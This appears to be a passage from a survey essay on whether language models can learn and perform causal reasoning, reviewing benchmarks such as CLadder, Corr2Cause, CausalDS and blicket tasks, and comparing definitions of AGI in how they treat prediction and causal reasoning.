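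In all these experiments, a passive learner was trained on data from an active expert. Lampinen and colleagues argue that much human writing provides similar data, since the results of an experiment are still interventional for someone who only reads about them in a paper. They also say that their systems were small and allowed few possible experiments, and that they expect active training to work better. The learner didn't have to decide which variables to consider, which is often the hardest part of real science.

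### When correlations and experiments disagree

Text contains both correlations and experimental results, which can conflict. For years, studies of medical records suggested that hormone therapy protected older women from heart disease, until a large trial reported in 2002 that it did not. A model trained on both needs to give the trial more weight.

*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tested something similar with small networks and simulated systems. In the test systems, X increased Y, but a hidden common cause made the two negatively correlated. Each network saw four records from a new system and had to predict Y after somebody set X to various values. Xun first gave the networks only passive records and varied the share of experimental examples in their training from none to all. The predicted effects grew larger with more experimental examples but still pointed in the wrong direction.

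Xun takes this as evidence against the idea that more experimental data teach causal direction. However, passive records of a system with a hidden common cause don't reveal the effect of X, so no amount of training on other systems could have made the answer certain. It is more informative to see what happened when the records included experiments on X:

| Records the network saw | Right direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
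|---|---|---|---|
| Four passive | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two passive, two experimental | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four experimental | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four errors in the last row are about as many as chance would produce, because the records were noisy. In the middle row, the networks had relevant experimental evidence but often followed the correlation. Doubling the number of experimental records didn't solve the problem, but when Xun removed the passive records, the average estimate rose from slightly negative to 56% of the true effect. The networks could already use experiments, but the correlations in the passive records had interfered.

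These networks read lists of numbers, not prose, and the results changed with the size of the network. A network about 36 times larger, given only experimental records, found the right direction in 14 of 50 systems and mostly predicted little or no effect. The study is therefore weak evidence of how today's language models would treat the hormone trial, but it does show that a network won't necessarily use the experiments in its training data properly. Some researchers want to change the training itself. *CausalNTP* (2026), for instance, proposes a way to train a next-word predictor to ignore changes in anything that doesn't cause what it is predicting, though so far only in an artificial setting.

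### Learning from testimony and from feedback

Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never looked at the data or run an experiment. They read it or somebody told them. If knowledge from testimony counts for people, it seems unfair to dismiss it in language models just because it came from text. Pearl compared language models to people who learn about causes from teachers who got their own knowledge from books.

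He thinks humans are still different, because we are born with a template for causal models and keep updating it. A comment on *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* adds that people can run trials on whatever interests them. A child who hears that the stove will burn her has already dropped, pushed and spilled many things, so she has some experience of making things happen. A model trained only on text has no such experience to connect with the words.

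The comparison with testimony shows that second-hand knowledge can be real knowledge, but not that language models have it. Suppose somebody has read that smoking causes cancer but can't see that there would be fewer cases if everybody stopped smoking. We would probably say that she had only memorised a sentence. To decide whether a model is in the same position, we need to look at what it can do with the fact.

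Defenders of language models also note that developers no longer train them on text alone. For example, a model might write a program, which software then runs, rewarding the model if the program works. When the model changes a line and the program stops crashing, it has intervened and seen the result. Human ratings are also feedback on the model's actions, but they mostly show how its answers affect the raters, so praise for an answer about aspirin is much weaker evidence about aspirin than a trial would be.

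Zečević and colleagues argue that further training does not affect their conjecture, because the model's causal facts would still come from the training data. This is plausible if the new data are more human-written text, but less plausible if they are results from running a program, since nobody wrote those results down for the model to repeat.

Pearl told Mackenzie that training by trial and error gets a machine to "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but he said it can learn nothing from this about a third move it hasn't tried, or about the effect of doing two things together. The claim about untried moves is too strong, because chess programs routinely evaluate positions that are new to them. He is right that combinations are difficult. Two drugs may each be safe alone but dangerous together, and testing each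 drug separately wouldn't reveal this. A causal model wouldn't reveal it either, unless somebody had included the interaction between the drugs.

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* combines text with feedback. Its language model proposes interventions on a simulated system, and further training teaches it to favour the informative ones. On a system of five variables, the median error of its estimates was 0.61, compared with about 2 for each of five other methods. With the three oscillators, the model aimed 62% of its interventions at the middle one, and its error was about a sixth of that from random interventions.

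The paper attributes the result to useful ideas about experiments that the model had absorbed from scientific text. This is possible, especially since textbooks recommend clamping the middle oscillator. But the experiments don't separate what the model learned by reading from what it learned from feedback. The researchers had also told it which variables affected which, so it only had to estimate the strength and form of the effects.

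### Recalling, applying and discovering

Much of the dispute over whether language models are parrots is about whether causal knowledge means recalling causal facts, applying them, or discovering new ones. For example, a model may recall that a drug thins the blood, apply this fact by warning a particular patient not to take the drug before an operation, or discover an effect of the drug that nobody knew about.

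Text alone is enough for recall. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports experiments in which adding training documents relevant to a fact generally helped the model learn it, and removing them generally hindered learning. But the model failed to learn some facts despite the extra documents, and learned others even after researchers removed the relevant documents they had found. Recall therefore involves more than copying out a sentence, though the researchers may have missed some documents containing the facts that the model still learned.

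The best evidence that networks can apply causal rules comes from networks trained to do so. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) trained networks on symbolic examples of rules, such as the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The networks learned to apply a rule several times in a row, which let them answer questions about more complex causal graphs than those in the examples.

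*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) found that language models in controlled settings could work out what would have happened in a particular case. As with the firing squad, this requires inferring the hidden background of the case and keeping it fixed. For example, Y might always be 2X plus a background amount. If we saw X = 3 and Y = 7, the background amount was 1, so Y would have been 11 if X had been 5. Both papers found that varied training data were important. They show that learning to predict sequences can produce these skills, but the researchers designed the sequences to teach those skills, and ordinary text is much less tidy.

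Text alone can also lead to discoveries, up to a point. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical articles described fish oil as making blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers in the cold. Nobody had connected the two. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, and a small trial later found that it did for some patients. Having read far more than any person, a language model could make many such connections, but testing Swanson's idea still required giving fish oil to patients.

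A system that can run its own tests can check a suggested causal link. Lampinen and colleagues' agents discovered causal links that never appeared in their training data, although only in tiny artificial worlds. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* compared adults with language models that could choose their own tests to find an unknown causal rule. Some models identified the complete rule as accurately as people did, but they may differ in how they choose tests and select evidence.

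## How well do language models reason about causes when tested?

In May 2023 a research team reported that language models were better than any earlier method at telling causes from effects when asked about familiar things, such as altitude and temperature. A month later, another team reported that models did little better than guessing when given lists of correlations between variables called A, B and C. Scores on both kinds of test have since risen. But a model can score well by remembering the answers or using a pattern in the questions, and a low score can result from misreading the question or making an arithmetic mistake.

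### Familiar causes

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. Systems based on these models chose the right direction 97% of the time. The best earlier method, which used measurements instead of names, was right 84% of the time.

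A model can answer such questions from what it has read about mountains. Kıcıman and colleagues found that the models also did well on datasets created after their training ended, so they had not simply memorised the tests. But the questions in a new dataset can still be about facts that were in the training data. The result shows that the models could recall causal knowledge and apply it to a question, which is useful to a scientist who needs a first sketch of a causal graph, but not that they could have discovered the direction of causation from measurements.

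The models also scored 92% on everyday counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if a woman who saw a fire had touched it. People get about 98% of these right. The models scored 86% when asked whether an event in a short story was a necessary or a sufficient cause of the outcome.

These percentages can mislead without a baseline. In one experiment in *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026), the open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was right on 73% of 125 items. Always answering "causal" would have scored 72%, because 90 of the items were causal. The model recognised 84 of those but also labelled 28 of the 35 non-causal items as causal.

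The human labels used to score models can also be unreliable. Zadrozny (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models*, reports that people who label causes in texts typically agree with each other only 30–70% of the time. Labellers are often told that a cause must come before its effect, but this rule conflicts with newspaper reports that politicians start smear campaigns because of an upcoming election. In Zadrozny's own experiment, newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 88–91% of causal relations between events, though models trained on similar text may also share the same mistakes.

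### CLadder

A test can measure reasoning instead of knowledge by including all the necessary information in the question. CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, has about 10,000 such yes-or-no questions spread over Pearl's three levels. *CRAwDAD* (2025) illustrates these levels with questions about coffee and exams. Do students who drink coffee get higher scores? If we made students drink coffee, would their scores improve? Would this student's score have been lower if he hadn't drunk any? Each CLadder question describes what affects what and usually gives some probabilities. Some versions use invented words or absurd claims, such as that ear shape affects the tar in people's lungs, so that ordinary knowledge doesn't help.

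In the original tests, GPT-3.5 was right 52.2% of the time and GPT-4 62.0%, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026). Guessing would score about 50%. Three years after those tests, Clarke, Karn and colleagues used the same software to generate 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% when it could reason step by step before answering.

Clarke and colleagues argue that this high score is poor evidence of causal reasoning. Many of CLadder's questions have a shortcut. For example, a question might say that 40% of students who don't drink coffee get a high score, compared with 65% of those who do, and ask whether drinking coffee would raise the chance of a high score. A model can answer by checking which number is bigger. This shortcut would fail for the hospital whose treated patients died more often because they were sicker, but CLadder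 evidently contains few such reversals.

To test how well shortcuts could work, the researchers trained a random forest on superficial features of the questions, such as the first two probabilities and whether the word "increase" appears. It scored 86.8% without access to the description of what affects what. They also trained four small language models on CLadder's public questions. The models' scores rose from between 52% and 64% to above 94% after 16,000 examples. The questions are widely available online, so commercial models have probably been trained on some too. Another team reported that the model o4-mini had produced text in CLadder's style without being asked to.

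These are good reasons not to take 94.7% at face value. But the scores for particular types of question suggest that shortcuts aren't the whole story:

| System | All questions | Counterfactuals without probabilities | "Collider bias" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 67.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5, answering at once | 81.4% | 70.1% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 94.7% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
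| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning first | 93.5% | 93.4% | 69.7% |

The counterfactuals in the third column resemble the firing squad puzzle, which requires following a chain of definite rules. The random forest did no better than guessing on these, while the newest models got about 94% right when they reasoned first. On collider bias questions, the right answer depends only on whether the question uses "affect" or "not affect", regardless of the numbers. This is the easiest shortcut, and the random forest found it every time. GPT-5.6 Sol should have found it too if it had learned CLadder's quirks from its training data, but it got 30% of these questions wrong.

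GPT-5.5 scored 70% on the counterfactuals without reasoning first and 94% when it did. Its training was the same in both cases, so the improvement can't come from having seen more of the test. It probably comes from working through the steps, though seeing similar questions may have taught the model which steps to take.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Without the background conditions and the description of what affects what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even without some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models were right 61–71% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models are unlikely to be doing formal causal reasoning. However, a model that guesses well when information is missing may still use that information when it is available. The results are better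 evidence that CLadder's questions can often be answered correctly without much of the information they supply.

In another experiment, removing the word "hard" from "hard-working" cut GPT-5.2's accuracy on one question from 100% to about zero over repeated attempts. On an almost identical question with different variables, its accuracy was only 8% to begin with. Both questions were about an overall probability and needed arithmetic but no causal reasoning. GPT-5.2 got 75% of such questions right when it answered at once and 99% when it reasoned first, so the erratic answers may be mostly arithmetic errors.

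The most puzzling result is on CounterBench, a test of counterfactual questions about abstract variables. All the commercial models that Clarke and colleagues tried, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. They take this as a sign that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to similar problems. But *CounterBench* (2025), the original paper, reports 68.0% for the much older Gemini 1.5 Flash and 75.8% for GPT-4o with a prompt that guided its reasoning. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, and GPT-4o scored 52.2%. The prompt or the scoring is a more likely explanation for the low scores than the models' reasoning, because an old model scored 24 points lower in the second study and a new model that gets 94% of CLadder's counterfactuals right did only about as well as chance.

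*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder's questions supply the causal graph and the numbers, so even a high score doesn't show that a model can decide whether the evidence justifies a causal conclusion. A doctor with a spreadsheet has to decide this first. *CausalT5k* (2026) tries to test this ability by pairing "sheep", claims backed by a sound study, with "wolves", claims that contain a trap. A model that doubts every claim will catch all the wolves but also reject the sheep.

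### Corr2Cause

The pessimistic result from June 2023 came from a test where the model has to work out the causal graph. For *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated over 200,000 problems with two to six variables and no hidden causes. Each problem lists which variables are related and which are independent, followed by a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it is true in every causal graph that fits the list.

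For example, suppose A is correlated with C, B is correlated with C, and A and B are independent. Then A must directly cause C, because the only graph that fits has A and B both causing C, as rain and a sprinkler's timer both cause wet grass. Now suppose A and B are correlated, but become independent once we know C. Then A might cause C and C cause B, the chain might run the other way, or C might cause both A and B. A may still directly cause C, but this no longer follows from the correlations.

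Only about 15% of the claims in the test are valid, so a model that always said "invalid" would be right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score. If P is the share of accepted claims that are valid, and R is the share of valid claims that the model accepts, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100 on this measure, compared with 20 for random guessing. The best of the 17 models, a much smaller one called BART MNLI, scored 33.

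After training on the problems, a small model called RoBERTa-Large MNLI scored 94.7, but its score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the claims and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. Renaming the variables wouldn't affect a system that had learned the rules of inference. These drops are much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the results of the CLadder deletions, because the changed problems still contained everything needed to solve them.

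Models that reason step by step have since done far better without any special training on the problems. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, give these results:

| System | Accepted claims that are valid | Valid claims accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 48% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 53% | 82% | 65 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 70% | 63% | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 73% | 88% | 80 |
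| o3-mini, four prompts | 91% | 78% | 84 |

The prompts described the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, or that become independent once we know the values of some other variables. Next it looks for variables with two separate causes, like the wet grass, and uses them to work out the direction of other links. Splitting these steps across four prompts raised o3-mini's score from 66 to 84, so many of its earlier mistakes probably came from losing track of intermediate results in a long problem.

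Both newer models came out in early 2025, and later ones would probably do even better. But because the prompts supplied the method, the scores show that a language model can carry out a known procedure for causal discovery, which an ordinary program can do without mistakes. They are weaker evidence of whether the model would have thought to use that procedure. None of these scores comes with a human comparison. Most people would find a six-variable problem very hard without training, and that would not be a good reason to call them unintelligent.

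### New stories

Another way to rule out memory is to ask about events after the model's training ended. CausalProbe, the test from *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, takes its questions from recent news articles. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) cites it as finding that performance drops sharply on causal questions newer than the training data. This fits the idea that models had been relying on recall. But new questions can also be harder than old ones, and ruling that out would require giving the same questions to a similar model whose training included the news. The result also conflicts with Kıcıman and colleagues' finding that models did well on new datasets, perhaps because a new article can describe familiar causes.

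*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) uses invented scenarios instead of news. It creates a causal graph, generates data from it, and has a language model write a matching story. In one story, farmers get a subsidy to irrigate their land. Whether they irrigate depends on the subsidy and on how easily water passes through the subsoil (its permeability), which also affects erosion directly. The agent being tested gets a table of data and has to say which variables a researcher must not adjust for when estimating the effect of irrigation on erosion. The data don't include the subsoil's permeability, so adjusting for the recorded variables can't remove the confounding. The agent has to notice this and decide whether the effect can be estimated another way.

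When the data and the story can't settle a question, the right answer is to abstain. On about 34 tasks that it marks simply right or wrong, including these, the results over three runs were:

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |

Fable 5.1's figure is hard to interpret because its provider's safety filters blocked some tasks. There are so few tasks that one more correct answer adds about three percentage points, so the smaller differences between models mean little. GPT-6 Astra's lead is larger than that, and it passed 94% of the tasks in all three runs.

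This is some of the best evidence that a language model can apply causal reasoning to unfamiliar cases. The stories and data are new, and the tasks mix causal questions with ordinary data analysis, including noisy measurements. But the stories describe the causal structure, so the agent doesn't have to discover it. The software is also public, so future models could learn its patterns, as Clarke and colleagues suspect has happened with CLadder.

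### Looking inside the network

Correct answers alone can't show whether a model reached them by representing causes and effects. Researchers can sometimes check by changing the network's internal activity and seeing whether its answer changes as it should, as others did with Othello-GPT's board. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues asked Alpaca, a language model with seven billion adjustable numbers, whether a price was between two limits. They found activity that seemed to record whether the price was above the lower limit and, separately, whether it was below the upper one. When they replaced this activity with activity from a different question, Alpaca's answer usually changed to match.

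That experiment shows that variables inside a language model can drive its answers, but the task was about numbers rather than causes. A similar test for the firing squad would be to find the activity that represents "soldier B fired" and switch it off. The model's answer should then be that the prisoner lives if A refuses to shoot, and its answer about whether the captain gave the signal should not change.

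The evidence on causal questions is more indirect. *Vernier* (2026) compares how well models answer versions of CLadder's questions that use different vocabulary. In two Qwen models, the gap between versions was largest for interventions and counterfactuals and smallest for associations. The paper interprets this as consistent with models partly relying on familiar words instead of working out the causal structure. Jin and colleagues, however, found that invented words made almost no difference on CLadder, so the effect may depend on the model. *Vernier* also describes an adjustment meant to close the gap. In the Qwen models, it raised accuracy on one version of the intervention questions to 100%. In another model, the gap closed only because accuracy fell from 67% to 60% on the version the model had done better on.

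### Judgements that people find hard

Suppose your car won't start, and the only possible reasons are a flat battery and an empty tank. Each has a 10% chance on any given day, independently of the other. The chance that the battery is flat is then about 53%. If the fuel gauge shows that the tank is empty, that chance drops back to 10%, because the empty tank already explains the problem. Psychologists call this "explaining away". The four-year-olds in the blicket experiment did something similar. Adults often lower their estimate too little, and they tend to treat independent causes as if they were positively correlated.

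In 2025 Hanna Dettki and colleagues gave people and four language models the same problems of this kind. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained causes away, as probability theory requires, but GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not. People and all four models wrongly treated the two causes as related, though Claude 3 Opus did so least. Human judgement is therefore an awkward standard for this skill, because a model that reasons better can resemble people less.

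Philosophers have harder cases, in which they disagree about what a cause is. They often draw these cases as networks of "neurons" that fire or stay silent, though the networks aren't meant to model brains. Vervoort and Nikolaev turned 25 such diagrams into text for language models. In the first, C makes D happen, and D makes E happen. A would make B happen, and B would also make E happen, but C prevents B. A and C both happen. The question is whether E happened and what caused it.

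The standard answer is that C caused E through D. A is only a backup, like the hospital's generator, so E would have happened even without C. GPT-4 answered correctly.

In 2023 and early 2024, GPT-3.5 identified the causes correctly in one diagram of the 25, and GPT-4 in 13. In February 2025 the results were:

| Model | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
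| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

The 2025 prompts required short answers that named only the earliest causes, so these scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's. Vervoort and Nikolaev think the prompts may partly explain why o3-mini did so badly. It did well on Corr2Cause, so it is unlikely to be very bad at causal reasoning in general.

Some of GPT-4's errors were failures of logic. In one diagram, E was due to happen unless F did. GPT-4 got several steps about what led to what right and correctly worked out that F didn't happen, but then misapplied "unless" and concluded that E didn't happen because F hadn't.

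Many of the diagrams come from a 2013 book by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, so a model may have been trained on discussions of them. But when Vervoort and Nikolaev replaced the letters with names such as "Aness" for two models, it made no difference, and rewording the prompts made only a small one. Marking the answers is a bigger problem, because where Paul and Hall didn't discuss a diagram, the researchers used their own intuitions. They then constructed a definition of "cause" that gave the expected answer in all 25 cases. They suspect that the average person couldn't match the models' scores, but they didn't test any people.

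### Choosing experiments

Unlike in the tests described so far, the agent in a blicket task gathers its own evidence, by choosing which objects to put on a machine. It has to find out which objects, called blickets, make the machine light up, and whether one blicket is enough or all of them are needed at once. If objects A and B light up the machine together but neither does alone, the agent still has to check the other objects before it can be sure of the rule.

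In 2014, Christopher Lucas and colleagues found that preschoolers learned more readily than adults that a machine needed two objects together to work, apparently because adults assumed that one would be enough. Alderete and colleagues describe a 2025 study by GX-Chen and colleagues in which language models shared the adults' bias, as well as earlier tests in which GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out causal structure from observations at all.

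In the April 2026 study by Alderete and colleagues at the company Amigo AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the standard task every time, whether the machine needed one blicket or all of them. Its instructions listed these as the only two kinds of rule, which made the adults' mistake easier to avoid.

The researchers then made the task harder by changing the rule without warning. At first the machine needed A and B. After the agent had set it off several times, the machine stopped responding to A and B and needed C, D and E together. The agent had to realise that its well-tested theory no longer held and find the right three objects out of five. Besides Sonnet on its own, Alderete and colleagues tested a version with a written plan that told it to explore, try combinations, reflect and verify. A third version also had a second model watching for signs that the rule had changed. Each played 50 times:

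| Agent | Answered before the change | Answered right after the change, before seeing any effect | Saw the new rule at work and got it right | Saw it and got it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet alone | 13 | 7 | 22 | 8 |
| With a plan | 3 | 14 | 31 | 2 |
| With a plan and a monitor | 4 | 3 | 41 | 2 |

The answers in the first column were all correct, because the old rule still held, and those in the second were all wrong. Overall, Sonnet was right 70% of the time alone, 68% with a plan, and 90% with a plan and a monitor. The plan made the agent much better at finding the new rule, but it also led the agent to trigger the change more often and then stop too soon, which the monitor mostly prevented.

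Alderete and colleagues argue that current AI agents cannot revise the range of hypotheses they consider, and that their design lets agents do so. Their own results partly contradict this. Without any help, Sonnet found the new rule in 22 of the 30 games where the change was detectable. With an easier new rule, where object C was enough by itself, it did so in 79 of 81. When it failed on the harder rule, it named all five objects as blickets, so it had detected a change but hadn't narrowed down the cause.

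The monitor looked specifically for a rule that had worked and then stopped working. When it found one, the software told the agent that the rule seemed to have changed. The designers had thus thought of the crucial hypothesis in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that the agent selects from a fixed set of hypotheses. The study is therefore weak evidence that the agent can invent new kinds of hypothesis, the ability Thomas thinks language models lack.

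The added software did not clearly help with two other changes to the task. When the right objects worked only 70% of the time, all three versions scored between 73% and 77%. When the objects also had to be placed in the right order, Sonnet without the software found the rule in 20% of games and the version with both additions found it in 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. Memorized facts about the world wouldn't help with any of these games, because the rules and the blickets were arbitrary, although a model's training data could have included descriptions of how the experiments work.

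### From recall to discovery

Recalling, applying and discovering causes are different skills that need different evidence, and the evidence is strongest for recalling causes and weakest for discovering them. By 2023, models could already recall familiar causal relations very well. The strongest evidence that they can apply causal information is that they now solve new problems where the known shortcuts fail, such as CLadder's counterfactuals and the invented stories in *CausalDS*. They did this much less reliably in 2023, so the early failures were not permanent limits of language models.

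Models' ability to discover causes is harder to judge because the tests supply much of what a real investigator would have to find. Corr2Cause lists all the variables, guarantees that none is hidden and gives every correlation without error. The blicket tasks provide a few objects and a machine that responds immediately. By contrast, when John Snow investigated cholera in London in the 1850s, he had to suspect the water before he could compare households with different water supplies, and most doctors at the time blamed bad air.

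## Do definitions of AGI include prediction and causal reasoning, and should they?

The best language models of 2026 can recall causal facts and apply causal information to new problems, but tests have not shown that they can discover causes as John Snow did. Whether they count as AGI anyway depends partly on the definition. In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. Their argument, described in the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, starts from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can handle nearly every cognitive task that people can. Other definitions are more specific, but few name prediction or causal reasoning.

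### Definitions by results

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't mention prediction or causal reasoning, though a lot of paid work seems to need both. A shopkeeper has to guess how many customers a price rise would drive away, and a mechanic has to work out why an engine stopped. But because the definition only requires "most" work, a system that outperformed humans at three quarters of all paid work would count as AGI even if it was hopeless at designing clinical trials.

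OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can make that much too.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play an unfamiliar card game equally well, but one needs 50 practice games and the other needs five million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. In Chollet's test, ARC, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after", and must produce the "after" for a new "before". This requires finding a rule and using it to predict a result. The solver can't change a grid to see what happens, so the test has little to do with causal inference. The third version, which the ARC Prize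 Foundation previewed in 2025, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to find out what each control does by trying it, which is causal discovery in a very simple world. Chollet's definition already covers this, because learning an interactive task quickly involves learning what one's actions do.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ranking AI systems by how well they perform and the range of tasks they can handle. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one at least as well as 90%. According to *AGI Defined*, a summary of the proposal, they rated the large models of that time as "emerging AGI", the level below "competent". Testers could include causal or forecasting tasks in this range, but the definition doesn't require it.

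### Definitions by a list of abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores tended to rise and fall together, a method that finds abilities in which people differ. If nearly all adults were about equally good at working out that a lamp is off because somebody unplugged it, the method wouldn't identify this as a separate ability, however much they relied on it. The absence of causal reasoning from the list is therefore weak evidence that general intelligence doesn't require it.

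Several of the tasks do test prediction or causal reasoning under other names. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10% of the total score, and the relevant parts are:

| Part of the test | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | 2% | What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete? |
| Induction | 4% | Find the rule behind a pattern |
| Planning | 1% | Arrange a trip that satisfies several conditions |
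| Adaptation | 1% | Sort cards by an unstated rule, using only feedback |
| Video anomaly detection | Part of 4% for perception | Is this clip physically plausible? |

The card-sorting task resembles the blicket machine whose rule changed without warning, because the tester changes the sorting rule partway through. A system that failed everything in the table and passed the rest would score about 90%, but it wouldn't count as AGI, which requires a score of 100%.

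GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. It lost the most points on storing new long-term memories, where it scored zero out of ten. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no scores for later models.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, points out that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition does not specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. That matters for causal reasoning, since a model could answer the question about the glass bottle correctly and still let go of the bottle when controlling a robot.

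*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, memory and problem solving. Shane Legg, whose earlier definition with Marcus Hutter listed no abilities, is a co-author. The paper proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the share of people each system outperforms in each faculty. It profiles three hypothetical systems but does not assess a real one.

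Their appendix does include causal reasoning. It lists "causal knowledge" as one kind of commonsense knowledge, and "causal problem solving" as one of four kinds of commonsense problem solving, itself one of five kinds of problem solving. If a tester weighted the entries at each level equally, causal problem solving would make up a twentieth of the problem-solving score, so a system could be terrible at it and still score well. Forecasting has no entry, and the closest are planning and "confidence calibration", the ability to estimate how likely one's own answer or action is to succeed.

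Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty on their list to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate this. They also think some aspects of human cognition may not matter for machines.

### Proposals that name prediction or causal reasoning

*Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) makes prediction central to AGI. In its tests, a system receives a stream of ten-bit inputs, which could be the on/off states of ten sensors, and must predict the next input after each one. The system has learned a repeated sequence once it can reproduce the whole sequence by using its own predictions as inputs. If it needs five repetitions of a seven-input sequence before it can do this, its learning time is 35 steps.

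Šprogar proposes twelve requirements for AGI, each with a test, and a system has to pass all twelve. Because the tests are published, somebody could write a program just to pass them, so he counts a pass only if the developers didn't know the tests. He says no system developed without that knowledge has been reported to pass.

He describes the requirements as necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient, yet he says that an unintelligent system which met all twelve would refute his hypothesis. Such a system would show only that the requirements are not sufficient, which he already accepts. A generally intelligent system that failed one of them would show that they are not all necessary, and people may be an example. His first requirement is that every copy of a system starts in the same state, with no knowledge of its environment, but no two newborn babies are identical. The second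 is that the same inputs always lead to the same internal state, but he admits that neurons are slightly random.

The system also can't affect what it will see next. If two of its ten sensors usually agree, it can learn to predict one from the other without learning which controls which. The framework therefore requires prediction but does not test causal inference, even though Šprogar writes about discerning the causes or regularities behind the inputs.

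*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Causal reasoning is one of the six that Bakshi, a lawyer, discusses in detail. The list has no separate entry for prediction, and he merged a candidate entry on building world models into one about attention.

He includes a constraint only if a system without the property could not become competent in some substantial class of domains. His best examples for causal reasoning come from law and economics. Courts use a counterfactual test to decide responsibility. In economics, Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that models fitted to past data can fail when governments use them to choose new policies, because people respond to the change. For instance, a past link between inflation and employment may disappear once a government tries to exploit it.

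These are good reasons to think that judges and economists need causal reasoning. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to become competent in any domain, including law and economics, so his definition already requires causal reasoning, and listing it separately only makes this explicit. He also writes that, as of early 2026, nobody disputed that current systems don't perform causal reasoning in Pearl's sense. That claim is hard to defend given how well the latest models do on CLadder's counterfactual questions.

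The definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | What it measures | Prediction | Causal reasoning | Verdict on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Share of valuable work done better than people | Implied | Implied | No test specified |
| Chollet | Efficiency at learning new skills | Implied | Implied if the tasks are interactive | A matter of degree |
| Morris and colleagues | Performance and range, compared with skilled adults | Implied | Implied | "Emerging AGI" in 2023 |
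| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Tested in part, not named | Tested in part, not named | GPT-5 at 57%, with AGI at 100% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties, compared with a sample of adults | Implied by planning | Named in two minor entries | None given |
| *Nature* commentary | Almost all human cognitive tasks | Implied | Implied | AGI is here |
| Šprogar | Twelve requirements for learning from signals | Named | Absent | No valid pass reported |
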